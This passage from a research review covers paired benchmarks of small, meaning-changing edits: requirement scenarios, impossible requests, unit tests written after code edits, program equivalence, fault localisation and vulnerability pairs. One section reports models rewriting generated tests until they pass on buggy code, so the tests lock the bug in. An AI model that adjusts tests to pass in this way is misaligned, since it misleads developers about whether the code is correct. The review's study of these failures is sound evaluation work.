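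The models chose correctly in 84.2% of attempts at the basic scenarios, but in only 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. Accuracy was between 82 and 93% for the other kinds of requirement, such as a shop that does not offer the service or a load too heavy to carry. Nineteen scenarios came in three versions with cues of different strength, such as a car wash 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest.

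HOB also included rewrites in which the requirement no longer applied, such as picking up a gift card from the car wash. Average accuracy on these was lower, at 73.9%, so some models may have been choosing to drive by default. HOB could not settle this because the rewrites changed too much, differing from the originals by an average of ten words in length. The model used for grading was also less reliable on these items, a problem discussed in the later section on automatic checks.

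Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios with much smaller edits. In one of them, changing "couch" to "lamp" changes which option makes sense, because a couch is too heavy to carry on foot. They call the version with the requirement Active and the version without it Removed. The two versions differ in length by at most two words.

Five trained human raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario passed only if at least four of the five agreed on the best option in each version and two other checkers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. Li and colleagues finalized each batch of scenarios before showing it to any model. The car wash question itself apparently failed, since its number in HOB is on the list of 15 scenarios that did not pass this validation even after a rewrite.

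### Scoring both versions

Ten models answered each prompt seven times in July 2026, choosing between two labelled options. They ran on default reasoning settings, so the results do not show the effect of switching a reasoning mode on or off.

The scoring uses two proportions. The first, pA, is how often a model chooses the cautious option (driving, in the couch example) in the Active version, where it is correct. The second, pR, is how often the model chooses the same option in the Removed version, where it is unnecessary. Selectivity is the difference between them:

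S = pA − pR

S is 1 for a model that always responds to the edit (pA = 1, pR = 0) and 0 for a model that always answers "drive" (pA = 1, pR = 1) or guesses. S is stricter than the share of pairs with both answers right, which would be about 25% for the guessing model.

Balanced accuracy puts the same information on the usual scale, where guessing gives 0.5:

balanced accuracy = (1 + S) / 2

GPT-5.4 had a pA of 0.92 and a pR of 0.31, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.805. Balanced accuracy is also the average of its accuracy on the two versions, 92% and 69%. On a test with only Active items, GPT-5.4 would have scored 92%, which is 11.5 points too high as a measure of whether it takes account of the requirement.

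The gap depends on which error is more common. GPT-5.4 missed a requirement that applied in 8% of its answers to Active items and acted on one that did not apply in 31% of its answers to Removed items. Half the difference between those rates is about 11 points. If a model made both errors equally often, single-item accuracy would be a fair summary.

| Solver | pA | pR | S | Balanced accuracy | Rank by pA | Rank by balanced accuracy |
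|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 8 | 7 |
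| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | | |

Scoring only the Active items overstated the accuracy of all ten models by 4 to 11 points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on those items because it never missed a requirement, but it drops to fourth when the Removed items are also counted, while DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. The gap between the two scores is statistically significant for every model, but the exact ranking is less certain because the margins of error for neighbouring models overlap.

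### Missing a requirement and inventing one

Both errors can come from giving the same answer to both versions of a scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the cautious option in both versions of 19 pairs, but there was no pair where it usually chose the option favoured by the obvious cue in both. Llama 4 Scout usually chose the cautious option in both versions of 39 pairs and the option favoured by the cue in both versions of another 19. Only one model got both versions of a pair wrong, and it did so for only one pair, so random slips explain little of this.

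The errors are not always equally serious. Someone who walks to the car wash comes home with a dirty car, but someone who drives to fetch a lamp still gets the lamp. Selectivity weights both errors equally. A high pR shows that a model is not using the edited word to decide, but much of the resulting advice would be only inconvenient.

The more serious error was most common in scenarios like the car wash. In the 16 pairs where an object had to be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly in 73% of answers to the Active version, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of requirement. GPT-5.4 answered these 16 correctly only 47% of the time, but it answered the rest correctly every time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said to drive 46% of the time on average.

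Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time on the 16 Active items, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem. Models trained recently enough to have seen discussion of the viral question could have benefited from it. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist quoted by IBM, said that the question no longer works as a test because models have learned it. GPT-5.4 scored 47%, which suggests that anything it may have learned about car washes did not carry over to similar errands.

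The models often failed to notice the requirement. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating it, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry, accuracy on Active items rose from 80% to 97% for Llama 4 Scout and from 92% to 97% for GPT-5.4. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference.

### How good the human reference is

DeepSeek V4 Pro's selectivity is 0.876, slightly higher than the raters' 0.867. The difference is far too small to show that the model is better, because V4 Pro's margin of error runs from 0.82 to 0.92. The other nine models scored below the raters.

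The human score is also biased upward, because it was computed from the same answers used to choose the items. Scenarios the raters disagreed about were likely to be dropped, which removed that disagreement from the score. At least four of five raters had to choose the expected option in each version, so their selectivity on any item that passed could not be lower than 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, a minimum that did not apply to the models. Some raters had also seen earlier versions of rewritten scenarios. A fresh group answering the same 100 pairs would probably score lower, and more of the models might then match them.

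Neither this figure nor the 71.5% from the poll is a good estimate of how people in general perform. The poll collected quick answers to one question, and CORE-100 tested trained raters on questions they had helped to select.

### Requests that cannot work at all

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues studied requests where no option is right. They propose that prominent details, especially numbers, lead a model to start calculating before it has checked that the task is possible. They call this salience bias. Their test set, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 such requests. The published examples are translations from Chinese.

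In one example, a user asks how many trips workers need to carry 300 kilograms of sand 120 metres in an open funnel, and how much it will cost. Each trip carries at most 8 kilograms and costs 8 yuan. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel. In another example, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise the score of an exam whose results are already out. In a third, a user wants to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens.

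A response counted as correct only if it identified the problem and declined to work out the plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this for 54.8% of the requests, and eight models were below 30%. The judge also recorded when a model identified the problem early but went ahead anyway. Adding the two percentages gives a rough measure of how often each model noticed in time:

| Model | Noticed and declined (%) | Noticed early but complied (%) | Total (%) |
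|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2 | 21.1 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 22.9 | 50.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 71.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 32.6 |

GLM-5.1 noticed the problem about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but declined only half as often, so much of the difference between them is in what they did after noticing. Some responses marked as failures may still have been useful, since a user who reads that a funnel cannot hold sand has learned the main thing, even if a cost estimate follows.

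Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time even after recognising the problem, but their calculation excludes every response in which the model recognised the problem and declined. With those included, GLM-5.1 complied in about 62% of the cases where it recognised the problem early.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but one of the lowest scores on SaliTrap. CORE-100 presents two options, one of which is right, whereas SaliTrap requires the model to reject the user's plan without any hint that this is allowed, so a model can be good at choosing between options and still rarely object to a request.

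The evidence that numbers in a request cause errors is weaker than the study's introduction suggests. Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers, and this held for all four types of impossibility in the set. But the study compared different requests, and those with more numbers may also have been longer or harder in other ways. The HOB comparison, which varied the strength of the cue within the same 19 scenarios, is better evidence that a prominent detail can lead a model to the wrong answer.

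Wu and colleagues also argue that the models know the relevant facts and fail to use them. They took cases where four models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked those models about the impossible step by itself. The models then gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. This is unsurprising, because they had already mentioned the problem in their first response. The result is little evidence about the more serious failures, in which a model calculated the whole plan without objecting.

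The low scores partly reflect how Wu and colleagues chose the requests. They kept requests that at least one strong model had failed and rewrote those that a model had handled correctly. They tested the requests on four of the 12 models they later scored, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 also did the rewriting and judged the answers. Up to five requests came from the same basic idea, so the 1,145 requests represent far fewer independent cases. Wu and colleagues state that the set is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur in everyday use.

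SaliTrap also has no matching requests that would work, such as the same sand job with a bucket instead of the funnel. A model that gave a plausible-sounding objection to every plan could do well on the funnel request, but it would fail the bucket request by objecting to a plan that works.

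## Writing tests for a program after a one-line change

Programmers often ask language models to write unit tests. A unit test runs one part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For the online shop's age check, `if age >= 18`, a test could enter an 18-year-old customer and pass if the program allows the sale. Programmers keep such tests and rerun them after later changes to check whether anything has stopped working.

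Suppose the shop decides to sell only to people aged 19 or older and changes the line from `if age >= 18` to `if age > 18`. A test that still expects a sale to an 18-year-old now fails, although the program is right. A programmer may spend time finding out that the test is out of date or, worse, trust the test and change the line back. But if someone removed the equals sign by accident, the same failing test has found a bug, and the code alone doesn't show which happened.

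### An expected 10 where the program prints 9

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, studied the tests that language models write for a program after a small edit. Their main example is a short Python program that reads a number n and then n strings of 1 to 10 characters, and prints the number of distinct strings. The loop that reads the strings begins with `for _ in range(n)`, so it runs n times.

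GPT-5.2 wrote seven tests for this program, and all of them passed. Haroon and colleagues then changed `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so the loop runs one fewer time and the program ignores the last string. They gave the edited program to GPT-5.2 in a new session, without the original or its tests. One of the new tests enters the number 10 and ten different strings, from "a" to "jjjjjjjjjj", and expects the program to print 10. The test passes on the original program but fails on the edited one, which reads only nine of the strings and prints 9.

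For comparison, they also edited the original program without changing its meaning, by adding the lines `else: pass`, which tell Python to do nothing if a condition is false. GPT-5.2 wrote another set of tests, and 80% passed, compared with 82% after the change to the loop. In this example, the pass rate doesn't show whether the model noticed the change in meaning. The expected result of 10 is better evidence that it didn't, because 10 is correct for the original program.

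### Eight models and fourteen kinds of edit

The full study used Java and Python programs from Project CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming-contest problems. The eight models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini (listed in one place as GPT-5), GPT-OSS 20B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Nemotron-3-Nano. Haroon and colleagues do not say whether any model used a reasoning mode. They prompted the models to write tests that would pass and run as much of the program as possible, based only on the code supplied. A model got a second attempt if its tests did not compile, but not if they ran and failed.

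For each model, the researchers collected 100 programs per language for which every test the model wrote had passed. They then edited these programs in up to 14 ways and asked for new tests each time. Five kinds of edit changed the meaning:

| Meaning-changing edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary shift | `range(n)` | `range(n-1)` |
| Changed logic | `a and b` | `a or b` |
| Changed arithmetic | `a + b` | `a - b` |
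| Swapped arguments | `f(sum, price)` | `f(price, sum)` |
| Changed role of a variable | `for x in data: total += x` | `for total in data: total += total` |

The other nine kinds of change preserved the program's behavior. Some added code with no effect, such as an empty loop, an empty condition, an empty `else` or an unused parameter. Others rewrote a comparison in an equivalent form, gave variables misleading names, removed the comments, or added misleading comments in English or Chinese. The study includes 22,374 program variants.

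| Average result | Original programs | After meaning-preserving edits | After meaning-changing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that pass (%) | 100 | 78.9 | 66.5 |
| Lines of code that the tests run (%) | 79.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Branches that the tests run (%) | 76.1 | 69.2 | 60.6 |
| Tests per program | 13.2 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

(A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision, such as the sale or the refusal after the age check.)

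GPT-5 Mini did best, with 82.9% of its tests passing after meaning-changing edits and 90.9% after meaning-preserving ones. Nemotron-3-Nano had the lowest rates that Haroon and colleagues mention, 40.7% and 55.9%. GPT-5.2's pass rate fell to 56.2% after meaning-changing edits, although its tests had covered more lines of the original programs than any other model's.

The models wrote 119,163 tests after meaning-changing edits, and 23,977 failed. Of those, 23,737 (99%) passed on the original program and also ran the edited code. This share ranged from 98.6 to 100% across the five kinds of edit. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns from their training and often overlook what an edit does.

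### How much of the fall the edits explain

The table starts at 100% because the study included only programs for which all the model's tests passed, so the pass rate could only stay the same or fall after the edit. Some programs will have met this condition partly by luck. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to try 2,155 Python programs to find 100 that met it. Haroon and colleagues did not check what happens when the model writes new tests for those same 100 programs without any edit, but some would probably have failed.

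The meaning-preserving edits are the nearest substitute. The pass rate fell by 21.1 points after those edits and by 33.5 points after the meaning-changing ones. The 12.4-point difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of changing the meaning, because the meaning-preserving edits were larger (an average of 2.4 lines, compared with 1.0) and several added misleading names or comments. The difference was 8 points for GPT-5 Mini and about 15 for Nemotron-3-Nano.

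The totals also seem inconsistent. The 23,977 failures are 20% of the tests, but an average pass rate of 66.5% implies a failure rate of 33.5%. The difference could come from averaging by program instead of by test, if programs with few tests had a higher failure rate.

Another mismatch, between the failure figures for the two kinds of edit, is harder to explain. The average pass rate implies that about a fifth of tests failed after meaning-preserving edits, and those tests should normally fail on the original program too. Tests that fail on both versions should then also have been common after meaning-changing edits, but they made up at most 240 of the 119,163, or 0.2%. The two figures probably count failures differently. Depending on which is more reliable, about 12 to 20% of the tests written after a meaning-changing edit expected the old behaviour.

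The fall in coverage is weaker evidence of misunderstanding, because an edit can make part of a program unreachable, and no test can cover that part.

Haroon and colleagues also report that only 29.3% of tests matched the earlier ones after meaning-changing edits, and 18.1% after meaning-preserving ones. They conclude that the models discarded most of their earlier tests, but the models never saw those tests. Two sets of tests written for the same unedited program would also differ, and the study does not measure by how much.

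### Recall or a guess at the intention

The 99% figure rules out careless arithmetic as the main cause, because a miscalculated result would usually be wrong for the original program too. But it does not show that a model had memorized the original. The string counter's purpose is clear from its code, in which the user types how many strings will follow and the program counts the different ones. A model that had never seen this program could still predict an output of 10 for ten different strings.

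The model could also have taken `n - 1` for a mistake. Haroon and colleagues describe the edit as a new requirement, with the last entry serving as an end marker or as extra information, but nobody told the model this. A programmer who saw the edited code without an explanation might well suspect an off-by-one error, a common mistake in which a loop runs one time too many or too few. Some of the other edits look even more like mistakes, such as `for total in data: total += total`, which no longer adds up the data and has no obvious purpose. Haroon and colleagues mention that a model may assume the edited code is a buggy version of the original.

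The prompt weakens this defence. The instruction was to write tests that pass on the supplied code, so the test should have expected 9 even if the loop looked wrong. The model could have noted a suspected bug in a comment, but the published test contains no such comment. The expected 10 is therefore an error under the prompt, though it is unclear whether it came from memory, a guess at the intention or overlooking the `- 1`.

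In earlier results, models' tests also matched the correct behaviour more often than the incorrect behaviour. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, asked 11 models without a reasoning mode to write tests for three well-known sets of short programming tasks. When the models received only an incorrect program, an average of 47% of their tests fitted the correct program, which they had not been shown, and 35% fitted the incorrect one, with some fitting both. Because the tasks are well known, the models could have learned the correct behaviour in training or inferred it from the code's apparent purpose.

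The incorrect code still had a strong influence. When Huang and colleagues supplied only a description of the task, 72% of the tests were correct. Adding an incorrect program to the description reduced this to 47%.

A more direct way to investigate why GPT-5.2 wrote 10 as the expected value would be to give it the edited program and the ten strings and ask only what the program prints, which doesn't depend on the programmer's intention. If the model answered 9, it could follow the edited loop, and the 10 in its test would more likely reflect a belief about what the program should do. If it answered 10 again, recall or a failure to notice the edit would be a more likely explanation than a guess at the programmer's intention.

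Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, ran this kind of test on ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. They made one small edit to each program, such as changing `a < b` to `a <= b`, and chose an input for which the two versions give different outputs. The model had to predict the output. If it gave the other version's output, they called the error "reversion".

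One set of programs contained common operations on lists, such as sorting and binary search. The other contained programs that the researchers had generated at random, which were unlikely to be in any training data. These are some of the results for the edited programs, in per cent:

| Model | Reasoning mode | Common programs: correct | Common programs: old output | Random programs: correct | Random programs: old output |
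|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Off | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Off | 68.1 | 28.5 | 77.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | Off | 80.1 | 16.0 | 93.5 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | On | 98.2 | 0.6 | 98.9 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | On | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o predicted every output of the unedited common programs correctly, but gave the old output for 16% of the edited ones. It almost never gave the old output for edited random programs. These are clear familiar-pattern errors, since the question was only about what the code does. They may not come from a memorized copy of the program, though, because the common programs had descriptive names such as `binary_search`, and the name alone could have suggested the usual result.

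The models with reasoning mode on made almost no such errors, so the newer models in Haroon's study could probably predict the 9 if they reasoned through the loop. Neither study shows whether they do this while writing a dozen tests at once.

### When the edit is a bug

Even a model that follows the code perfectly cannot tell from the code alone whether a test should expect 10 or 9. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, sort tests into four groups by running them on a version with a bug and on a correct one. The same grid also works for an intended change:

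| Edited program | Original program | If the edit was intended | If the edit was a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test fails | Test passes | The test is out of date | The test has found the bug |
| Test passes | Test fails | The test checks the new behaviour | The test protects the bug |
| Test passes | Test passes | The test does not check the change | The test misses the bug |
| Test fails | Test fails | The test is faulty | The test is faulty |

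A developer who runs the tests only on the current program sees the first column. The test that expects 10 belongs in the first row, which Haroon and colleagues count as a failure to adapt. Charoosaei and colleagues made similar edits, such as replacing an arithmetic operator or a comparison, but treated each edit as a bug, so a test in the first row counts as a success in their study.

They inserted such bugs into 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, using only bugs that the projects' own tests had missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code before the change, the new code with the bug, and a list of the differences, and wrote tests for the new code. Depending on the project, 8 to 17% of the tests enforced the buggy behavior, and only 2.4 to 4.8% detected the bug.

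The procedure explains at least part of why this looks like the opposite of Haroon's result. Haiku 4.5 saw the result of running each test and could revise the test, for up to six turns, until it passed on the code with the bug. A test that expected the correct behaviour would fail at first, which would give the model a reason to rewrite it. Under this procedure, GPT-5.2 would probably have changed its 10 to a 9, which is right if the last string is an end marker and wrong if someone made a mistake. Existing tools work in much the same way and keep only tests that pass. A later section discusses running tests as a safeguard.

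In one of the SciPy cases, the bug reversed a check for a missing setting, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The generated test required that error. The developer would see a passing test and have no reason to look further. When someone later corrected the check, the test would fail, and the correction would appear to have broken something.

To see how long such tests last, Charoosaei and colleagues reinserted each bug into later versions of the same project. By the last version, 83 to 91% of the tests still protected their bug. The projects' own tests at some point exposed 36% of these bugs in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

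Telling a model to look for bugs helps somewhat. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), when the prompt asked for likely bugs and corrections, the model's tests found 14 more bugs on average, a 19% increase. The share of tests that matched neither the buggy program nor the corrected one also rose, from about 16% to 18%, because the model sometimes guessed wrongly what the program was meant to do.

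### Asking the programmer

Meta has tried to settle the question by asking the person who made the change. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tests for risky code changes before they take effect. It looks for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new, as in the first row of the grid. *DiffTestGen* (2026) also describes a way to generate tests whose results differ before and after a change.

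In September and October 2025, the Meta team contacted 41 engineers about such failures and asked whether the new behaviour was intended. Eight of the cases were bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. The other 33 did not lead to a confirmed bug, even though the team had screened for the cases that looked most suspicious. A test that fails after a change is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, at least in Meta's code.

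Becker and colleagues found that engineers answered fastest when the message described the change in behaviour and left out the test code. For the string counter, the message could be "Ten different strings used to give 10 and now give 9. Is this expected?" Whoever made the change could answer in seconds. But writing the message requires both versions of the program, and the models in Haroon's study had only the edited one.

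The team also collected signs that a change in behaviour is unintended. For example, the programmer may have described the change as refactoring, which means reorganising code without altering what it does, or a list may become empty although no edited line affects it directly. A model can use written information such as the programmer's description when it has it. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results for ten real bugs from a stated requirement, without seeing the code. Their results agreed more often with the requirement than with the program. For the string counter, one sentence saying that the last entry is an end marker would have given GPT-5.2 the information it needed to expect 9.

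## Reading code for equivalence, bugs and security fixes

A model that reviews code often has more information than the edited program alone. A programmer may ask it whether two programs do the same thing, which line causes a known fault, or whether a function still has a security flaw. Small edits cause models to make errors in all three tasks.

### Comparing two programs

Two programs are equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) introduces CETBench, a test of equivalence built from Python solutions to programming-contest problems. The researchers started with four kinds of pair: two copies of one correct program, two different correct solutions to the same problem, a correct and an incorrect solution, and solutions to two different problems. They then applied one to five randomly chosen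 edits to each pair, drawing on seven types of edit. Each type has a version that preserves the program's behaviour and one that changes it.

| Edit | Preserves behaviour | Breaks behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping if and else | Reverses the condition and swaps the two blocks | Reverses the condition but leaves the blocks in place |
| Changing a `for` loop to a `while` loop | Converts it correctly | Adds a mistake, such as a faulty update of the loop counter |
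| Flipping a condition | `a < b` becomes `not (a >= b)` | `a < b` becomes `a >= b` |
| Renaming a variable | Renames it everywhere | Renames it in some places only |
| Inverting a true/false variable | Inverts the variable and all its uses | Inverts the variable but not its uses |
| Reordering | Swaps two independent lines | Swaps two lines when one depends on the other |
| Splitting a calculation | Stores part of it in a new variable | Does so incorrectly, so that the result changes |

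Oza and colleagues ran the programs on the contests' test inputs to check that each edit had the intended effect. They asked the models whether the two programs in each pair were equivalent, without telling them what the programs were for. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the pairs that were equivalent to begin with.

| Model | Identical: unedited | Identical: after breaking edits | Identical: after preserving edits | Different solutions: unedited | Different solutions: after breaking edits | Different solutions: after preserving edits |
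|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 0.2 | 98.0 | 90.3 | 16.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 99.5 | 30.5 | 98.0 | 79.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 81.0 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 77.4 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 100.0 | 90.5 | 98.5 | 70.8 | 78.4 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100.0 | 93.0 | 90.5 | 53.8 | 92.6 | 54.8 |

The first three models have no reasoning mode, and the description of the main experiment gives no reasoning setting for the other two.

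The identical pairs are the easiest to interpret. A breaking edit changes the correct answer from "equivalent" to "not equivalent", so every error is the answer that was right before the edit. Mistral almost always made this error, GPT-4o made it in 19% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 7%. These pairs need not involve a famous problem, but the errors are closely related to familiar-pattern errors, because the strong resemblance between the two programs suggests "equivalent", much as the wording of a riddle suggests its usual solution.

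The results for different solutions are easier to misread because GPT-5.1 appears to have caught 92.6% of the breaking edits, but had also labeled nearly half of the equivalent, unedited pairs "not equivalent". Oza and colleagues found that the models' reasoning was wrong in many of these correct answers. It attributed the different results to the two algorithms themselves and left out the edit that actually made them differ.

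One example comes from a contest problem that asks for the longest stretch in a row of 1s and 2s where a block of one number comes right before an equally long block of the other. The program keeps two counters, `c` for the current block of 1s and `d` for the current block of 2s. In the edited copy, the code for the first number still uses the counters this way, but the loop that handles the remaining numbers swaps them, so the program counts the first number separately from the rest of its block. For the row 1 1 2 2, the original prints 4 and the edited copy prints 2.

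GPT-4o described the algorithm correctly, but it wrote that the loop in the edited copy adds 1s to `c` and 2s to `d`, which is true only of the original. It pointed out that the edited copy has `if not a != 1` where the original has `if a == 1`, and correctly said that the two conditions are equivalent. It called this the only difference and concluded that the programs were equivalent.

GPT-4o gave that answer when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, but it got the same pair right when it gave only a verdict. Across all the identical pairs with breaking edits, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 65.5% when it wrote out its reasoning, while GPT-5.1's stayed at 93.0%. GPT-4o's accuracy without written reasoning also fell, to 58.0%, when the prompt included information about the edits.

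The scores partly depend on the mix of edits. Renaming a variable in only some places often leaves a name that the program never defines, which is easy to spot. Without that type of edit, GPT-4o's accuracy on identical pairs with breaking edits was 75.5%. Oza and colleagues call the models' errors surprising because people spot such differences easily, but they cite no measurement to support this.

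### Misleading names and comments

Two other studies use edits that preserve the program's behaviour, so a model that changes its answer has not made a familiar-pattern error. The studies can still show whether a model relies on surface cues, such as variable names, when it reads code.

In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten models, from small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, find faults in code. They inserted a one-line fault, such as a plus changed to a minus, into each of about 1,300 Python and Java programs. They gave the model the program and a description of what it should do, and asked it to name the faulty line. Whenever a model found the fault, they changed names, comments or other features that do not affect the program's behaviour, and asked again in a new session. The models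 then missed 78% of the faults they had found before.

One of the programs solves the puzzle of placing a number of queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. A loop that checks one of the diagonals used `n-1` instead of `n`, so the program ignored the last row. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found this fault. The researchers left it in but renamed the function `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens` and the variable `board` to `final_result`, and added a comment saying that the function checks how many queens are on the board. Claude then identified a harmless line that adds an empty list to the results as the fault.

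After the researchers gave variables misleading names, the models still found 29% of the faults they had found before. The figure was 26% with misleading comments and 20% with dead code, which is code that never runs. In one car simulation program, a model blamed a line in the dead code, which could not have affected the result.

The 78% probably overstates the effect of these changes. As in the study of test writing, some of the first successes may have been lucky, and the researchers did not repeat the task on the unchanged programs. Most models had found well under half of the faults on the first attempt. There is some evidence that the changes matter, because the results got worse as more changes were made. In Python, the models found 43% of the faults again after one change and 29% after eight. But some of the 57% lost after a single change could be ordinary variation between runs.

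In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked nine models to predict what a program returns for a given input. One of their edits replaced a meaningful variable name such as `arr` with a random string such as `eAJMfVcq`. In their example, two small models predicted the original program's output correctly, though one needed a hint that its first answer was wrong. Both failed on the renamed version, even after five rounds of feedback.

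This example is not typical of the overall results. On a set of 479 contest programs, Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 100% to 68.1% after renaming, but GPT-5.2's rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.5%, and all seven open models also improved. The improvements may partly reflect the scoring, because the researchers made up to two renamed versions of each program and reported the share of programs a model got right, which may have given the model two chances on some programs. Gemini's drop is harder to explain this way, and it also lost about 10 points on a second set of programs, so some models evidently depend on names more than others.

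Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report much larger drops, of up to 70 points, for an edit called loop unrolling, which moves the last one or two passes of a loop outside it. These figures are doubtful. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 both fell from almost perfect scores to between 29 and 30% after this edit. Their scores would be this similar if only about 30% of the programs had a suitable loop and the others were counted as wrong.

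Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also cite earlier work showing that people can deliberately exploit this kind of weakness, at least in small code models.

### A flawed function and its patch

Security fixes offer natural paired items, because a flawed function and its patched version often differ by only a few lines. A useful detector has to flag the flawed version as vulnerable and clear the patched one. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, describe a 2016 fix to Linux code that requested a work queue, a list of jobs to run later. Such a request can fail when memory is short, but the code used the result without checking that it had received a queue. The fix added the missing checks and code to clean up after a failure.

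In 2024 Ding and colleagues released PrimeVul, a collection of flawed functions from open-source C and C++ projects, along with their fixes. It had stricter labels and fewer duplicates than earlier collections, and it introduced paired scoring for this task. *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that did well on earlier tests scored close to random guessing on PrimeVul's pairs. Asking a model to reason step by step raised its score, but the score was still below that of random guessing.

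*AEGIS* (2026) shows how F1, a more common score, can hide this problem. PrimeVul's paired test set has 435 flawed functions and 435 patched ones. A program that flags all 870 finds every flaw, and half of its alarms are correct. F1 combines those two rates into a score from 0 to 1, and this program gets 0.67 even though it cannot distinguish any flawed function from its patched version.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven models on pairs from six collections, including PrimeVul. Each model saw one function at a time and gave three verdicts on it, and the majority counted. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, which left room for written-out reasoning. The models got between 6 and 25% of pairs right. These are the results for the largest collection, a sample of 1,000 pairs:

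| Model | Pair correct (%) | Both flagged (%) | Both cleared (%) | Reversed (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 0.52 |
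| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 0.61 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, mainly because it flags almost every function. A program that flagged every function would score about the same.

The share of correct pairs also needs some care. A model that flags functions at random with probability p gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%, and it reverses equally many. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones:

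net score = correct pairs − reversed pairs

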